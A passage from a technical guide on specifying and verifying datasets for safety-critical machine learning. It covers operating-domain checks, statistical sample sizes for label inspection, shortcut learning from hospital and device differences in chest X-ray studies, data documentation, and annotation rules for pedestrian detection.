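If the data lacks a record that a check needs, the check may have to use a substitute. LARD (Landing Approach Runway Detection), a public dataset for landing aircraft, combines synthetic images with frames from landing videos on YouTube. The operating domain in Cappi, Cohen and colleagues' *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (2024) limits the distance to the aiming point on the runway to between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles. The image generator records a distance for each synthetic image, but the videos have no recorded distance. Cappi and colleagues therefore use the time left until landing instead, assuming that aircraft land at comparable speeds.

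This is good enough to compare the general shape of two distributions, but not to decide whether a particular frame belongs in the dataset. Eighty seconds before landing, an aircraft flying at 140 knots is 3.1 nautical miles away and outside the domain, while one flying at 110 knots is 2.4 nautical miles away and inside it.

For medical data, *Training and test data specification* (2023), from the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), lists details that a specification must state, including the device and its model, the firmware version, the place and time, the sampling rate and who created the data. The firmware version matters because an update can change a camera's automatic exposure halfway through data collection. If the files don't include the version, nobody can separate the images taken before the update from those taken after it.

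### The height of the sun

Picard and colleagues describe one automatic check in full. A program reads the time and GPS position of each image and uses Astropy, an astronomy library, to compute the sun's elevation, its angle above the horizon. The program adds each image to the matching band of a histogram, then compares this histogram with the one in the data specification.

The calculation can be approximated by hand. If *φ* is the latitude, *δ* the sun's declination on that date and *H* its hour angle (15 degrees for every hour from solar noon), the elevation *h* satisfies

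$$\sin h = \sin\varphi\,\sin\delta + \cos\varphi\,\cos\delta\,\cos H$$

At an equinox, *δ* is zero. In Paris, at latitude 48.9 degrees, the sun is then 19.2 degrees high four hours after solar noon and 9.8 degrees high five hours after it. If the camera clock were one hour slow, an image taken at five hours would move from the band below 10 degrees into the next one. The plan therefore needs to specify the time zone as well as the time.

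The decision criterion is that the error for each category "must not exceed 10%", which could mean 10 percentage points or 10 per cent of the specified share. Suppose the specification calls for a low sun in 5 per cent of images and the dataset has it in 0.5 per cent. The gap is 4.5 percentage points, so the dataset passes on the first reading. It fails on the second because it lacks 90 per cent of the low-sun images it should have.

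On the first reading, a band with a specified share of 10 per cent or less could be empty. The second reading is safer here but too strict for very rare conditions. If a band should hold 0.1 per cent of 10,000 images, it needs between 9 and 11. A random sample from the right population would land in that range only about 36 per cent of the time. A better criterion for a training set would be a minimum count, such as 450 low-sun images in 10,000. A test set that must match the proportions in service also needs an upper limit.

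Sorting by elevation alone also puts images with a low sun behind the train, which lights the signal, in the same band as images with a low sun behind the signal, which dazzles the camera. To tell them apart, the program needs the sun's compass direction, which Astropy can also supply, and the camera's heading, which has to be recorded too.

Some checks have no numerical criterion. Cappi and colleagues judge much of LARD from graphs, and conclude from a plot of aircraft positions that the training images span the whole approach cone, the region of space that the operating domain allows. But this plot doesn't show how many images break some other condition, which a count would show. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* notes that engineers can check each image against the operating domain using either its metadata or characteristics of the image itself.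 The revised dataset, *LARD 2.0* (2026), labels each runway as inside the domain or in an extended version of it, so anyone can make such a count.

### What data-testing tools can test

Several software libraries run checks of this kind on tables, which for images means tables of metadata and labels. With Great Expectations, engineers write readable assertions. *A Unified AI System For Data Quality Control and DataOps Management* (2025), which uses the library in a regulated setting, gives as examples that the values in a column lie between two limits, that a column has no empty entries, and that a table has a certain number of rows. The same system also uses TensorFlow Data Validation, which checks data against a schema, a summary of the statistics expected in each column. *Data Collection and Quality Challenges in Deep Learning* (2021) explains that the tool derives the schema from earlier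 data, a user approves it, and the tool then reports where new data do not match it. The user decides whether to correct the data or the schema.

For the railway company, such tools could confirm that every image has a time and position, that every label is on the permitted list and that each signal state has enough images. They could not find a red lamp labelled yellow, because "yellow" is a permitted label. *Evaluating Data Quality Tools* (Rehberger, Hütter and colleagues, 2026) compares the public documentation of six tools, including Great Expectations and Amazon's Deequ. None of the six used a language model to look for errors of meaning. The three open-source tools gave no measure of uncertainty with their results and found only exact duplicates, so they would count two successive video frames that differ in a few pixels as separate images.

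Rules that a tool infers from data can also reproduce gaps in that data. If the company let a tool derive the schema from its summer photographs, the tool might treat April to September as the normal range of dates. It would then accept another summer of images and report the first winter image as an anomaly.

In *PrismaDV*, Chen, Phani and Schelter (2026) measured how often inferred rules fail. They assembled 63 cases, each with a data sample, a program that uses such data, one new batch that suits the program and one that does not. Deequ, working from the sample alone, rejected 19 of the suitable batches and accepted 36 of the unsuitable ones. TensorFlow Data Validation made 31 errors of each kind. The best version of PrismaDV, which also gives a language model the program's code, rejected 2 suitable batches and accepted 15 unsuitable ones.

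A second test covered 1,500 decisions about deliberately corrupted batches, some of which did no harm to the program in question. The best version of PrismaDV had the highest overall score and the fewest false alarms, 112 on 827 harmless batches, but it let through 305 of the 673 harmful ones. Deequ missed only 113, largely because it rejected 84 per cent of all batches. Where a missed fault could injure someone, a team should look at false alarms and missed faults separately instead of relying on the overall score.

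Formal methods can give a stricter answer for some properties. Park, Geißler and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame the Model, Verify the Data*, use a solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical formulas can all be true together. One of their properties is that a feature has no large gaps. If *x*₁ to *x*ₘ are its values in the dataset and *d* is the permitted distance, the property is

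$$\neg\exists p\;\forall i:\;|p - x_i| > d$$

In words, no point *p* in the feature's range is further than *d* from every sample. This would improve the sun check. A band from 0 to 10 degrees can hold the right number of images even if the sun is above 8 degrees in all of them, and the gap test would expose that. (For a single feature, sorting the values and looking at the differences gives the same answer.)

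How engineers write a formula affects whether the solver can finish. When Park and colleagues used a recursive formula to check the balance of labels in bank data, the solver reached its ten-minute limit at 10,000 records. When they wrote the conditions explicitly, the solver checked 40,000 records in under 0.4 seconds.

The method applies only to properties that someone can write as a precise condition on the data. The team must define "representative", for example, before anyone can write a check for it. *A Model-Driven Pipeline for Data Quality Specification and Operationalization* (2026) finds that translating requirements into executable checks is still mostly manual.

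### How many samples to inspect

When a program cannot check a requirement, people have to look at the images, and they usually have time for only a sample. Many projects skip even this. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) found that, of the publications it examined that used human annotation, only 18 per cent reported an error rate, and almost all of these estimates had very wide margins of error.

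The size of the sample follows from a short calculation. Suppose a fraction *p* of the labels is wrong and inspectors check *n* of them at random. The chance that they find no error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For the 95 per cent upper bound, find the error rate at which this chance is 5 per cent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a check of 300 samples finds no errors, the exact 95 per cent upper confidence bound on the true error rate is 0.99 per cent, which supports the statement "below 1 per cent". If the true error rate were above this bound, the check would have had less than a 5 per cent chance of finding no errors.

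If the inspectors find *k* errors, the bound is the value of *p* that satisfies

$$\sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j} = 0.05$$

| Errors found | Approximate bound | Bound for 300 samples | Samples needed to support "below 1 per cent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/*n* | 0.99% | 299 |
| 1 | 4.7/*n* | 1.57% | 473 |
| 2 | 6.3/*n* | 2.08% | 628 |
| 3 | 7.8/*n* | 2.56% | 773 |

The plan must set the sample size and the permitted number of errors in advance. Suppose a team checks 299 labels, finds one error, checks another 174 to reach 473, and accepts the dataset if those 174 contain no errors. Allowing this second check means that a dataset with exactly 1 per cent of wrong labels passes about 7.6 per cent of the time instead of 5 per cent.

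In *On Efficient and Statistical Quality Estimation for Data Annotation*, Klie, Haladjian and colleagues (2024) recommend acceptance sampling, which can allow for a second sample from the start. The US military originally used the method to judge equipment on delivery. The team decides only whether to accept a batch and doesn't estimate its error rate. It chooses an error rate it would accept, a higher one it would reject, and the permitted risk of a wrong decision at each. In the two-stage version, the team accepts the batch if the first sample has very few errors, rejects it if it has very many, and otherwise draws a second sample. Klie and colleagues found that acceptance sampling needed up to 50 per cent fewer inspections than confidence intervals for similar guarantees.

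The rule "no errors in 299" also often rejects good datasets. A dataset with 0.5 per cent of its labels wrong, half the permitted rate, fails this test 78 per cent of the time. Allowing up to three errors in 773 samples reduces that to about 54 per cent.

The plan should also specify whether the bound is one-sided. Klie and colleagues use a two-sided interval, which leaves 2.5 per cent on each side, so the upper limit for a clean sample is about 3.7/*n*, or 1.2 per cent for 300 samples. The formulas above also assume that the sample is less than about a tenth of the dataset. For small batches, Klie and colleagues use the exact distribution for sampling without replacement. In a batch of 1,000 labels, a clean sample of 258 is enough to rule out ten or more errors at the same level of confidence.

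All these figures depend on how people select and inspect the samples. Errors within one image tend to occur together, so Klie and colleagues advise sampling whole images instead of single boxes. For the railway company the unit should be larger still, because 50 frames from one approach probably share the same wrong label. Inspectors also miss things. If they notice only four errors in five, 300 apparently clean samples support a limit of about 1.25 per cent. (How to choose and test inspectors belongs to the audit of labels.)

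The bound also applies only to the dataset as a whole. If the sun is low in 0.9 per cent of the images and every one of those is mislabelled, the overall error rate can still be below 1 per cent. Each condition that matters for safety therefore needs its own sample.

### Testing the check itself

Software testers have two standard ways to find mistakes in a program like the sun check, and Abbaspour and colleagues apply both to data requirements. In the first, testers divide the possible inputs into equivalence classes, which are groups of inputs that should all give the same result, and try a few from each. Abbaspour and colleagues use the example requirement that the training and validation sets consist of at least 10,000 images, all fully annotated. They list seven imaginary datasets. Those with 11,000, 12,500 and 15,000 annotated images should pass. Those with 9,000, 7,500 and 5,000 should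 fail, and so should one with 11,000 images of which only 9,500 are annotated.

These cases would catch a program that ignored missing annotations, but not one that required *more than* 10,000 images or one with its limit mistakenly set at 9,500, because no dataset has between 9,000 and 11,000 images. It's also unclear whether the training and validation sets need 10,000 images each or together, so a tester can't write the expected result for two sets of 6,000 until someone decides.

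In the second method, boundary-value analysis, testers try inputs at the limit and just on either side of it. Abbaspour and colleagues use it for the requirement that at most 70 per cent of a pedestrian is hidden. Values of 69.8, 69.9 and 70.0 per cent should pass, and 70.1 and 70.2 should fail. A sixth case, in which the annotator recorded 70.0 incorrectly, should also fail. A program that reads only the recorded value cannot distinguish this case from a correct 70.0. It needs a second measurement, from another annotator or from a simulator that knows the pedestrian's full outline. Measurements from two annotators would also show how far they differ. If annotators typically disagree by 10 percentage points, their measurements are too imprecise to enforce the limit to a tenth of a point.

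Both methods test whether the program implements the requirement, not whether the requirement is useful. The 10,000 images could all show one street, filmed in under six minutes, just as a single drive could supply the 2,200 test frames. If fully annotated, the images would pass, but a model trained on them may fail on other streets. They would pass even if the annotators had marked every pixel as road, because the criterion only counts annotations. Abbaspour and colleagues ask reviewers to confirm that 10,000 images are statistically adequate for the operating domain, but reviewers cannot judge that from the number alone.

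The occlusion limit does more harm than good if it is the only requirement on partly hidden pedestrians, because a dataset with only fully visible pedestrians would meet it. The boundary tests confirm that the program reliably rejects the hardest images.

A team can find such requirements with the same test cases. Besides datasets that violate the wording, it should invent datasets that satisfy the wording and would still leave the hazard in place, and record "fail" as the expected result. Some examples:

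| Requirement as written | Useless dataset that passes | What to add |
|---|---|---|
| At least 10,000 fully annotated images | Six minutes of one street | Minimum numbers of streets and days |
| 5 per cent of images with a low sun | The sun is always behind the train | Separate minimums by direction |
| Every image has a time | The camera wrote its factory default time into every file | A comparison with the train's own log |
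| Each signal state appears in at least 1,000 images | All the red signals are on one line | A minimum number of signals for each state |

When the program passes one of these datasets, it is working correctly and the requirement needs to change. The team can invent the datasets in an afternoon without any images, so they can do it before collection, while it is still easy to add heading or a log entry to the records.

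## Checking the conditions under which data were collected

If every red signal in a dataset comes from one place, a model can learn the wrong cue even when all the labels are correct. Suppose trains meet so few red signals that the railway company sends staff to a depot to photograph some with a second camera. Every image of a red signal in the dataset then shows sidings in the background and has the second camera's slightly warmer colours. The model can give the right answers by recognising the depot or the camera. If the test images were collected in the same two ways, it will score very well, but it may miss a red signal on the main line.

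Researchers call such a feature a shortcut. It correlates with the answer in the data, but not reliably in operation. The food bowl beside every cat was a shortcut. Here the shortcut comes from the collection conditions, which are the sensors, places, times, people, instructions and selection rules that produced the data. The training algorithm has no information about which features matter to a train driver or a doctor, so the model may rely on any feature that fits the labels.

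### What a model can score by recognising the hospital

In a hypothetical project, two hospitals pool 5,000 chest X-rays to train a pneumonia detector. Hospital A treats the sickest patients and supplies most of the positive cases.

| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Hospital B | 100 | 3,900 | 4,000 |
| Both | 900 | 4,100 | 5,000 |

A model that answers "pneumonia" for every image from A and "no pneumonia" for every image from B is right 800 + 3,900 = 4,700 times, an accuracy of 94 per cent. Yet it is useless in both places, because it raises a false alarm for all 200 patients without pneumonia in A and misses all 100 cases in B. A random split keeps the same proportions in the test set, so test accuracy would also be about 94 per cent.

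Medical studies often report the area under the curve (AUC) instead of accuracy. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen positive image a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. For a model with only two answers, the AUC depends on the share of positive images it flags and the share of negative images it flags by mistake:

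$$\text{AUC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{800}{900} - \frac{200}{4{,}100}\right) \approx 0.92$$

Within either hospital alone, the same model has an AUC of 0.5. Scoring each site separately therefore exposes it at once.

### Chest X-rays since 2018

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018), Zech, Badgeley and colleagues found this effect in real data. They used 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health Clinical Center (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital and a network at Indiana University. Of the Mount Sinai images, 34.2 per cent were labelled as showing pneumonia, compared with only 1.2 per cent at NIH and 1.0 per cent in Indiana. They trained one neural network on NIH images, one on Mount Sinai images and one on both, and kept the Indiana images for testing. The table gives the AUCs on images the networks had not been trained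 on.

| Trained on | NIH | Mount Sinai | NIH and Mount Sinai pooled | Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both hospitals' images scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.733 and 0.805 when each hospital's images were tested separately. The pooled score was probably higher because the network ranked Mount Sinai images above NIH images. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gave 0.861.

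To test this explanation, Zech and colleagues built groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. When 5 per cent of patients at each hospital had pneumonia, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test set and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9 per cent at Mount Sinai and 0.1 per cent at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled test set but fell to 0.641 in Indiana.

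The Indiana figures are imprecise because only 39 images there showed pneumonia. They also aren't evidence that pooling hospitals' training data is harmful, since the network trained on both had the highest Indiana score in the first experiment. The misleading figure was the pooled test score. Labelling may also explain part of the difference between the hospitals. At Mount Sinai, an image counted as positive if the radiologist explicitly mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser rule than at the other two hospitals.

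Many early COVID-19 detectors had a more extreme version of the problem because their positive and negative training images came from different sources. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt such a detector. They combined 112,120 negative images from NIH with 408 images, 312 of them positive, from a public collection of journal figures and other online pictures. On these images, a model that recognised only each image's source would have an AUC above 0.999.

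The rebuilt detector reached an AUC of 0.992 on new images from the same sources and 0.76 on images from the Valencia region of Spain. DeGrave and colleagues then trained a detector on the Valencia images, expecting fewer shortcuts because the positive and negative cases came from one region. Its AUC was 0.995 on new Valencia images and 0.70 on the first dataset. The negative images had come from a single hospital and the positive ones from several, in a different period, so an image's source still indicated its label.

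To see what a COVID-19 detector relied on, researchers took a positive and a negative image and swapped the small markers that show the patient's left or right side. The detector's estimated probability of COVID-19 for the negative image rose from about one in a million to about one half. Only four of 1,000 random patches of the same size raised it more. This test used a single pair of images, but maps of the pixels that most influenced the detector also frequently highlighted the markers.

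Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of network on each of four large public datasets and tested them on all four. Performance fell substantially outside the training dataset, even though they used only images taken from the same direction. Another model identified which dataset each image came from almost without error. The drop in performance was pronounced in F1 and AUPRC, but these scores also tend to fall when a disease is rarer in the new data, so shortcuts may not explain all of it.

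The problem extends beyond X-rays and differences between hospitals. *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models* (2026) studies shortcuts that arise from differences between two imaging devices, and warns that even one device can create them. If a team examines all the patients first and the healthy volunteers months later, wear or a software update in between will make the two groups' images differ for reasons unrelated to their health.

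### What to record with each sample

The ITU's list of device, firmware, place, time and creator is a start, but a search for shortcuts needs a fuller record of each sample:

| Fact | What to record | Shortcut it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Device | Make, model, serial number, firmware | One unit photographed most of the red signals |
| Settings | Exposure, contrast, resolution, position of the camera or patient | Sick patients lay down and healthy ones stood |
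| Processing | Every crop, conversion and compression, with the software version | One archive inverted its images |
| Site | The hospital and department, or the line and signal | One ward had most of the cases |
| Time | Date and time with time zone, plus dates of repairs and updates | Positive cases came before an update and negative ones after it |
| Operator | A code for the person and the version of the instructions | One operator put arrows on suspicious areas |
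| Selection rule | Why someone collected this sample, and which similar ones the team left out | Staff used the portable scanner for patients too ill to move |

Recording the hospital's name isn't enough, because collection conditions can differ between departments. At Mount Sinai, a neural network distinguished ward images from emergency department images without error in 6,254 test images, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1 against 32.8 per cent). Zech and colleagues learned afterwards that the departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and that the archive stored the emergency images with black and white reversed. They noticed this only when they looked through the images by hand.

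Engineers can also use the record to compare the collection chain with the one used in operation. They write down both chains step by step, from the object to the numbers that enter the model, and mark each difference. For the depot photographs, the differences would include a different camera, a standing photographer instead of a moving train, and no windscreen. For each difference, the engineers either explain why it is harmless or test whether it is. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of an experimental vehicle whose movements differ from those of the final car. The team assumes that this doesn't affect the video used to estimate the distance to the vehicle ahead. It could test the assumption by driving both vehicles along the same road and comparing the estimates.

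Device settings are worth checking even when the images look alike to a person. In *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023) showed with COVID-19 X-rays that contrast and sharpness, which depend on the equipment and its settings, can be shortcuts.

### Tabulating, predicting and holding out sites

The easiest check is a table of site against label, like the one for hospitals A and B. A reviewer can use it to calculate, without training a network, the AUC a model could reach using only the site. In the study by Zech and colleagues, Mount Sinai supplied 14,515 of the 15,868 pneumonia images from the two training hospitals, and 27,881 of the 138,648 images without pneumonia. The formula above gives an AUC of 0.857, close to the 0.861 on the test set. A verification plan could set a limit for this AUC, such as 0.55, and apply the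 same limit to the device, month and operator.

The table doesn't show whether the site can be identified from the samples. To find out, the team trains an ordinary classifier to name the site, keeping all images of the same patient or signal on the same side of the split. It then compares the classifier's accuracy with the largest site's share of the samples. In the X-ray study, always answering "NIH" would have been right for 71 per cent of the test images, while the network was right for 99.8 per cent.

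If the classifier succeeds, the team can hide the features it suspects and repeat the test, but this may not help much. Zech and colleagues divided each of 100 NIH images into 49 regions, and on average 36 of the regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95 per cent certainty. Cropping out the corner markers would have left most of the evidence in place. If the classifier fails, that is only weak reassurance, because a better one might succeed.

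Recognising the site helps a model predict the label only if the two are correlated. Balancing the labels across sites is therefore a more reliable remedy than simply adding devices or sites, which may leave the correlation in place. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that every institution supply both positive and negative cases, and that clinicians help to identify possible shortcuts.

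Balancing the data after collection discards most of it. Keeping equal numbers of positive and negative images from each hospital would leave 400 images from A and 200 from B out of 5,000. If one hospital has no positive cases, balancing is impossible. DeGrave and colleagues point out that a popular family of training methods also fails in that situation. These methods try to make the model ignore which hospital an image came from, which then also means ignoring the disease.

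Whatever the table looks like, the team should test on whole sites held out of training. If it has several sites, it can leave out each one in turn, train on the rest and report each score separately. The number of sites then limits the conclusion more than the number of images does. If a model works at all five held-out sites chosen at random, the formula for clean samples gives an upper bound of 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or 45 per cent, on the share of sites where it fails. To lower the bound to 5 per cent, the team would need 59 sites without a failure.

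Some shortcuts also pass this test because they exist everywhere. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, so in many hospitals a drain in the image is correlated with the diagnosis. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites an earlier experiment in which a network had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without them. The patients who most need the detector are those without a drain, since nobody has treated them yet. The paper also reports similar findings for several newer models trained on image-text pairs. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists another such shortcut, pen marks on photographs of skin lesions.

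A site test can't find such shortcuts, so the team needs an expert who knows what happens before and after someone takes the image. The team can then score the model separately on images with and without the suspected feature, or change the selection rule to collect only images taken before treatment.

### Reused, filled-in and simulated data

Many teams did not collect all their data themselves, or changed them afterwards. AMLAS requires a data generation log, which records the decisions made in collecting, processing and adding to the data. Many different datasets could meet the same requirements, and the log explains how this one does. The guidance by Hawkins and colleagues asks for different entries depending on where the data came from:

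| Kind of data | What the log should contain |
|---|---|
| Reused from another project | Why the data carry over to the new use, with every assumption about their relevance |
| Collected with a similar system | The compromises made, and why the data are still valid |
| With missing values | How the team filled them in, and why the method suits this system |
| Altered copies of real samples | How the team made them, and why the simulated conditions reflect reality well enough |
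| Simulated | The simulator's configuration, so that others can repeat the collection and check the simulator |

The entry for reused data has to be specific. A team that uses data from American hospitals for a British system should state how patients, policies and equipment differ and how those differences affect the system. Teams often can't provide this detail for public datasets. Rafferty and Rajan note that most public X-ray datasets do not document exposure settings or processing, and that most contain images at much lower resolution than hospitals use. One defensible choice is to train on such data but test only on images from the real collection chain.

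Filling in missing values can hide the patients who matter most. In an AMLAS example, a system predicts heart disease, but many records lack a blood pressure reading. Because blood pressure correlates with age, the team fills the gaps by linear regression, using a straight line fitted to the patients whose values are known. A 60-year-old whose real pressure is 190 might then enter the dataset with 138. The filled-in values also lie exactly on the line, so if one hospital rarely records blood pressure, a value on the line identifies that hospital.

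The log should mark each filled-in value so that the team can compare how often values were filled in at each site and for each label. The team can also test the filling method by deleting some known values, filling them in and measuring the error. For blood pressure, for example, this test covers only patients whose blood pressure someone chose to measure, and they may differ from the rest.

Adding altered copies of images to a dataset can also introduce a shortcut. Hawkins and colleagues describe a cancer detector that must tolerate images rotated by up to 15 degrees, so the team adds rotated copies. If the team rotated only the positive images, because they are rare, blank corners would appear only in images with cancer, and the detector could learn to rely on them. The team should process both classes in the same way.

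Simulated data need the most elaborate argument. Hawkins and colleagues want the team to identify the gaps between the simulator and the real world and to show that these gaps "are not material in the construction of a safe system". In simulated rain, for example, drops might fall between the lamp and the camera but never settle on the lens.

A team can test whether a gap between simulated and real images matters by recreating real scenes in the simulator and comparing the model's answers scene by scene. Comparing totals isn't enough, because a model that reads 190 of 200 signals correctly in both sets of images may still give different answers on 20 scenes. The team can also train one model with the simulated images and one without, and test both on images of real rain. It should also treat the simulator as another site in the table of labels by site, because if every pedestrian in the road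 is simulated, the model may learn to recognise the simulator.

The evidence needed that simulated images match real ones depends on how the images are used. If they are only in the training set, a test on real images will show whether they did harm. If they are in the test set, any difference from real images directly affects the result. Teams most need simulated tests when they can't obtain real images, such as those of a child running in front of a fast car. They can film a dummy on a test track and compare that with the simulator, but they should record in the log their assumption that the comparison also holds for a child.

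### Documentation for people and programs

A team that reuses a dataset depends on what the dataset's makers wrote down. *SIEVE* (Mbodji, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes several formats for recording this information. A datasheet is a structured questionnaire about why and how people made a dataset and what its limitations are. Croissant-RAI is a vocabulary for recording such information, including details of labelling and the dataset's life cycle, in a form that programs can load and validate. A program could then reject a dataset whose entry for the collection process is empty, although it couldn't check whether a completed entry is true.

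Datasets often have no documentation to check. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (Yang, Liang and Zou, 2024) examined all 24,065 dataset repositories on the sharing platform Hugging Face as of 16 March 2023. Of these, 10,054 had no dataset card, the description that accompanies a dataset, and 6,578 had an empty one. That left 7,433 repositories, or 30.9 per cent, with a card that had any content. Mbodji and colleagues cite this audit of 7,433 cards, but their reference number leads to a survey about blockchains.

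These documented datasets accounted for 95 per cent of downloads, but the content of their cards was uneven. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86 per cent of cards had something in all five recommended sections, but the section on social impact, biases and limitations made up only 2.1 per cent of the text. Yang and colleagues also found that the section on dataset creation, where the collection conditions belong, consistently received little attention. The count is more than three years old, and the number of datasets on the platform was then doubling every 18 weeks, so today's share may be quite different.

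Mbodji and colleagues propose adding evidence to such descriptions with a "Confidence Card". It would give the number of samples checked, the number of violations found and a range for the true violation rate that stays valid however often people look at the interim results. This would solve the problem of drawing a second sample after a failed check. Their example card lists 7 violations in 2,500 samples, gives an upper limit of 0.48 per cent and marks the dataset as clean at a tolerance of 0.5 per cent. But the paper's own formula gives an upper limit of about 0.83 per cent, so the card should read "pending" until someone has checked more samples.

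## Specifying and checking labels

Labels can be wrong even when a team has fully documented a dataset's sites, devices and selection rules. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards for evaluating machine learning* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) examines how doctors label photographs of the retina for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that can cause blindness. The doctors grade each image as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative (the most advanced stage), and also look for macular oedema, a swelling at the centre of the retina. The paper contains an example of each way a label can fail.

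| Failure | Example from the retinal study | Check |
|---|---|---|
| The label breaks the instruction | Doctors overlooked microaneurysms, tiny bulges in blood vessels that are a sign of the disease | An inspector relabels a random sample without seeing the first label |
| The instruction is ambiguous | Some specialists counted fatty deposits within two disc diameters of the centre as a sign of oedema, others only within one | Several annotators label the same images independently and discuss the differences |
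| The label measures the wrong thing | The deposits only stand in for oedema, which doctors need stereoscopic images or a depth scan to diagnose properly | The team compares the labels with a separate measurement of what it needs to know |

A team needs all three checks. An inspector who applies the one-diameter rule correctly will approve every label that follows it, whether or not the patient has oedema. A careful project can also end up with inconsistent rules. Krause and colleagues resolved the disagreement about distance within each set of images, but they used two diameters for the validation set and one for the test set, so "oedema" meant something different in each.

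### Where to mark a pedestrian

In the AMLAS example, a system must locate pedestrians to within 50 centimetres of their true position, so annotators mark the part of the body closest to the roadway. Without this rule, one annotator might mark the front foot of a walking adult and another the middle of the body. If the feet were 70 centimetres apart, the marks would differ by 35 centimetres even though neither annotator made a mistake.

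This matters because testers compare the model with the label and not with the pedestrian. If *m* is the model's position, *l* the label and *t* the true position, then

$$|m-t| \le |m-l| + |l-t|$$

If a requirement allows errors of up to 50 centimetres and labels can be 10 centimetres off, the model's output has to be within 40 centimetres of the label before the team can be sure that it meets the requirement. If labels can be 35 centimetres off, the output has to be within 15 centimetres.

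The AMLAS wording still leaves questions open. If a pedestrian is already standing in the road, no part of the body is "closest to the roadway". An annotator also has to decide whether a pram or a pushed bicycle counts as part of the person, and where to put the mark when a parked car hides the feet. (Hawkins and colleagues say that a requirement must cover partly hidden people, but their example wording does not.)

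The rule also needs to specify what the annotator measures with. Suppose the camera is 1.4 metres above a flat road and has a focal length of 2,000 pixels. The feet of a pedestrian at distance *Z* metres then appear 2,000 × 1.4 / *Z* pixels below the horizon, or 56 pixels at 50 metres. At that distance, moving the annotator's mark vertically by one pixel changes the calculated distance by about 90 centimetres. Nobody can label the distance to within 50 centimetres from that image alone, so the requirement has to call for another measurement, for example from lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

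### What goes wrong between companies

Carmakers often buy labels from outside firms, whose annotators may never meet the engineers who know why a label matters. For *Automotive Perception Software Development*, Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues (2023) held seven interview sessions with 19 people from three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation company in the Swedish car industry. The researchers then discussed the results at a workshop with 25 people, five of whom they had interviewed.

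The interviewees worried more about inconsistent classes than about boxes that were a few pixels off. One described the same type of object getting different classes from image to image because hundreds of annotators had read the specification differently. At the workshop, consistency got the most votes of any annotation problem and pixel precision got none, though only 31 votes were cast on annotation, about five of them for consistency. The advice to put consistency before precision also depends on the safety requirement, and in the pedestrian example, precision matters a great deal.

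Many of the problems arose because buyers had never written down what they wanted. One interviewee said customers typically sent abstract requirements, such as never missing a pedestrian. When the instructions did not cover a case, annotators did not know whether to guess or to mark the object as unclear. Some worked under time limits that could lower quality. Buyers who knew nothing about the process could not judge how reliable the labels were. Suppliers struggled to define the quality metrics that carmakers asked for.

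Saeeda, Mohamad and colleagues (2025), in *RE for AI in Practice*, found similar problems in 19 interviews with 20 people from six companies and four research organisations. Interviewees in 16 of the interviews mentioned gaps in the guidance for rare or ambiguous cases, such as whether a construction worker counts as a pedestrian. Supervisors changed labels because they interpreted a rule differently from the annotator. Requirements changed in the middle of projects, and finished batches went back for correction. One interviewee's team could not trace a fault to the version of the annotations that caused it. Another interviewee said that correcting errors caused by a tight budget cost three times as much as labelling properly the first time.

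Both studies report what practitioners remember and believe, and neither measured error rates in the companies' data. They are still a good guide to what a contract should specify: how annotators mark unclear objects, how much time they get per image, how many labels someone re-checks, and which version of the guidelines applies to each batch.

### DARS: a negotiation card and a set of rules

Several of the same researchers developed DARS, the annotation template that Peng and colleagues propose. It has two parts. The buyer and the annotation firm first fill in an Annotation Negotiation Card, which has six fields:

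- the objectives of the system and the model
- the operating context and the required mix of samples
- ethical and legal constraints
- tools, classes and file formats
- quality checks and feedback
- who owns the guidelines and how they change

They then turn these agreements into individual rules. Each rule covers a standard case, an edge case or an exception, such as an image that annotators should flag instead of labelling. Here is a hypothetical rule for the pedestrian example, based partly on Peng and colleagues' rule for partly hidden people:

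| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Identifier and type | Accuracy-4, edge case |
| Link to the card | Objective: locate pedestrians to within 50 cm |
| Stimulus | An object hides the pedestrian's feet |
| Context | Urban street, pedestrian on the pavement |
| Response | Draw the box round the full estimated body, including the feet on the ground. Mark the point of the body nearest the road, using the lidar data. Leave out prams, umbrellas and bicycles |
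| Rationale | The braking system predicts the pedestrian's path from this point |
| Acceptance criterion | In 300 staged scenes with surveyed positions, every mark is within 10 cm |
| Visual example | Two annotated images, one with a parked car and one with a hedge |

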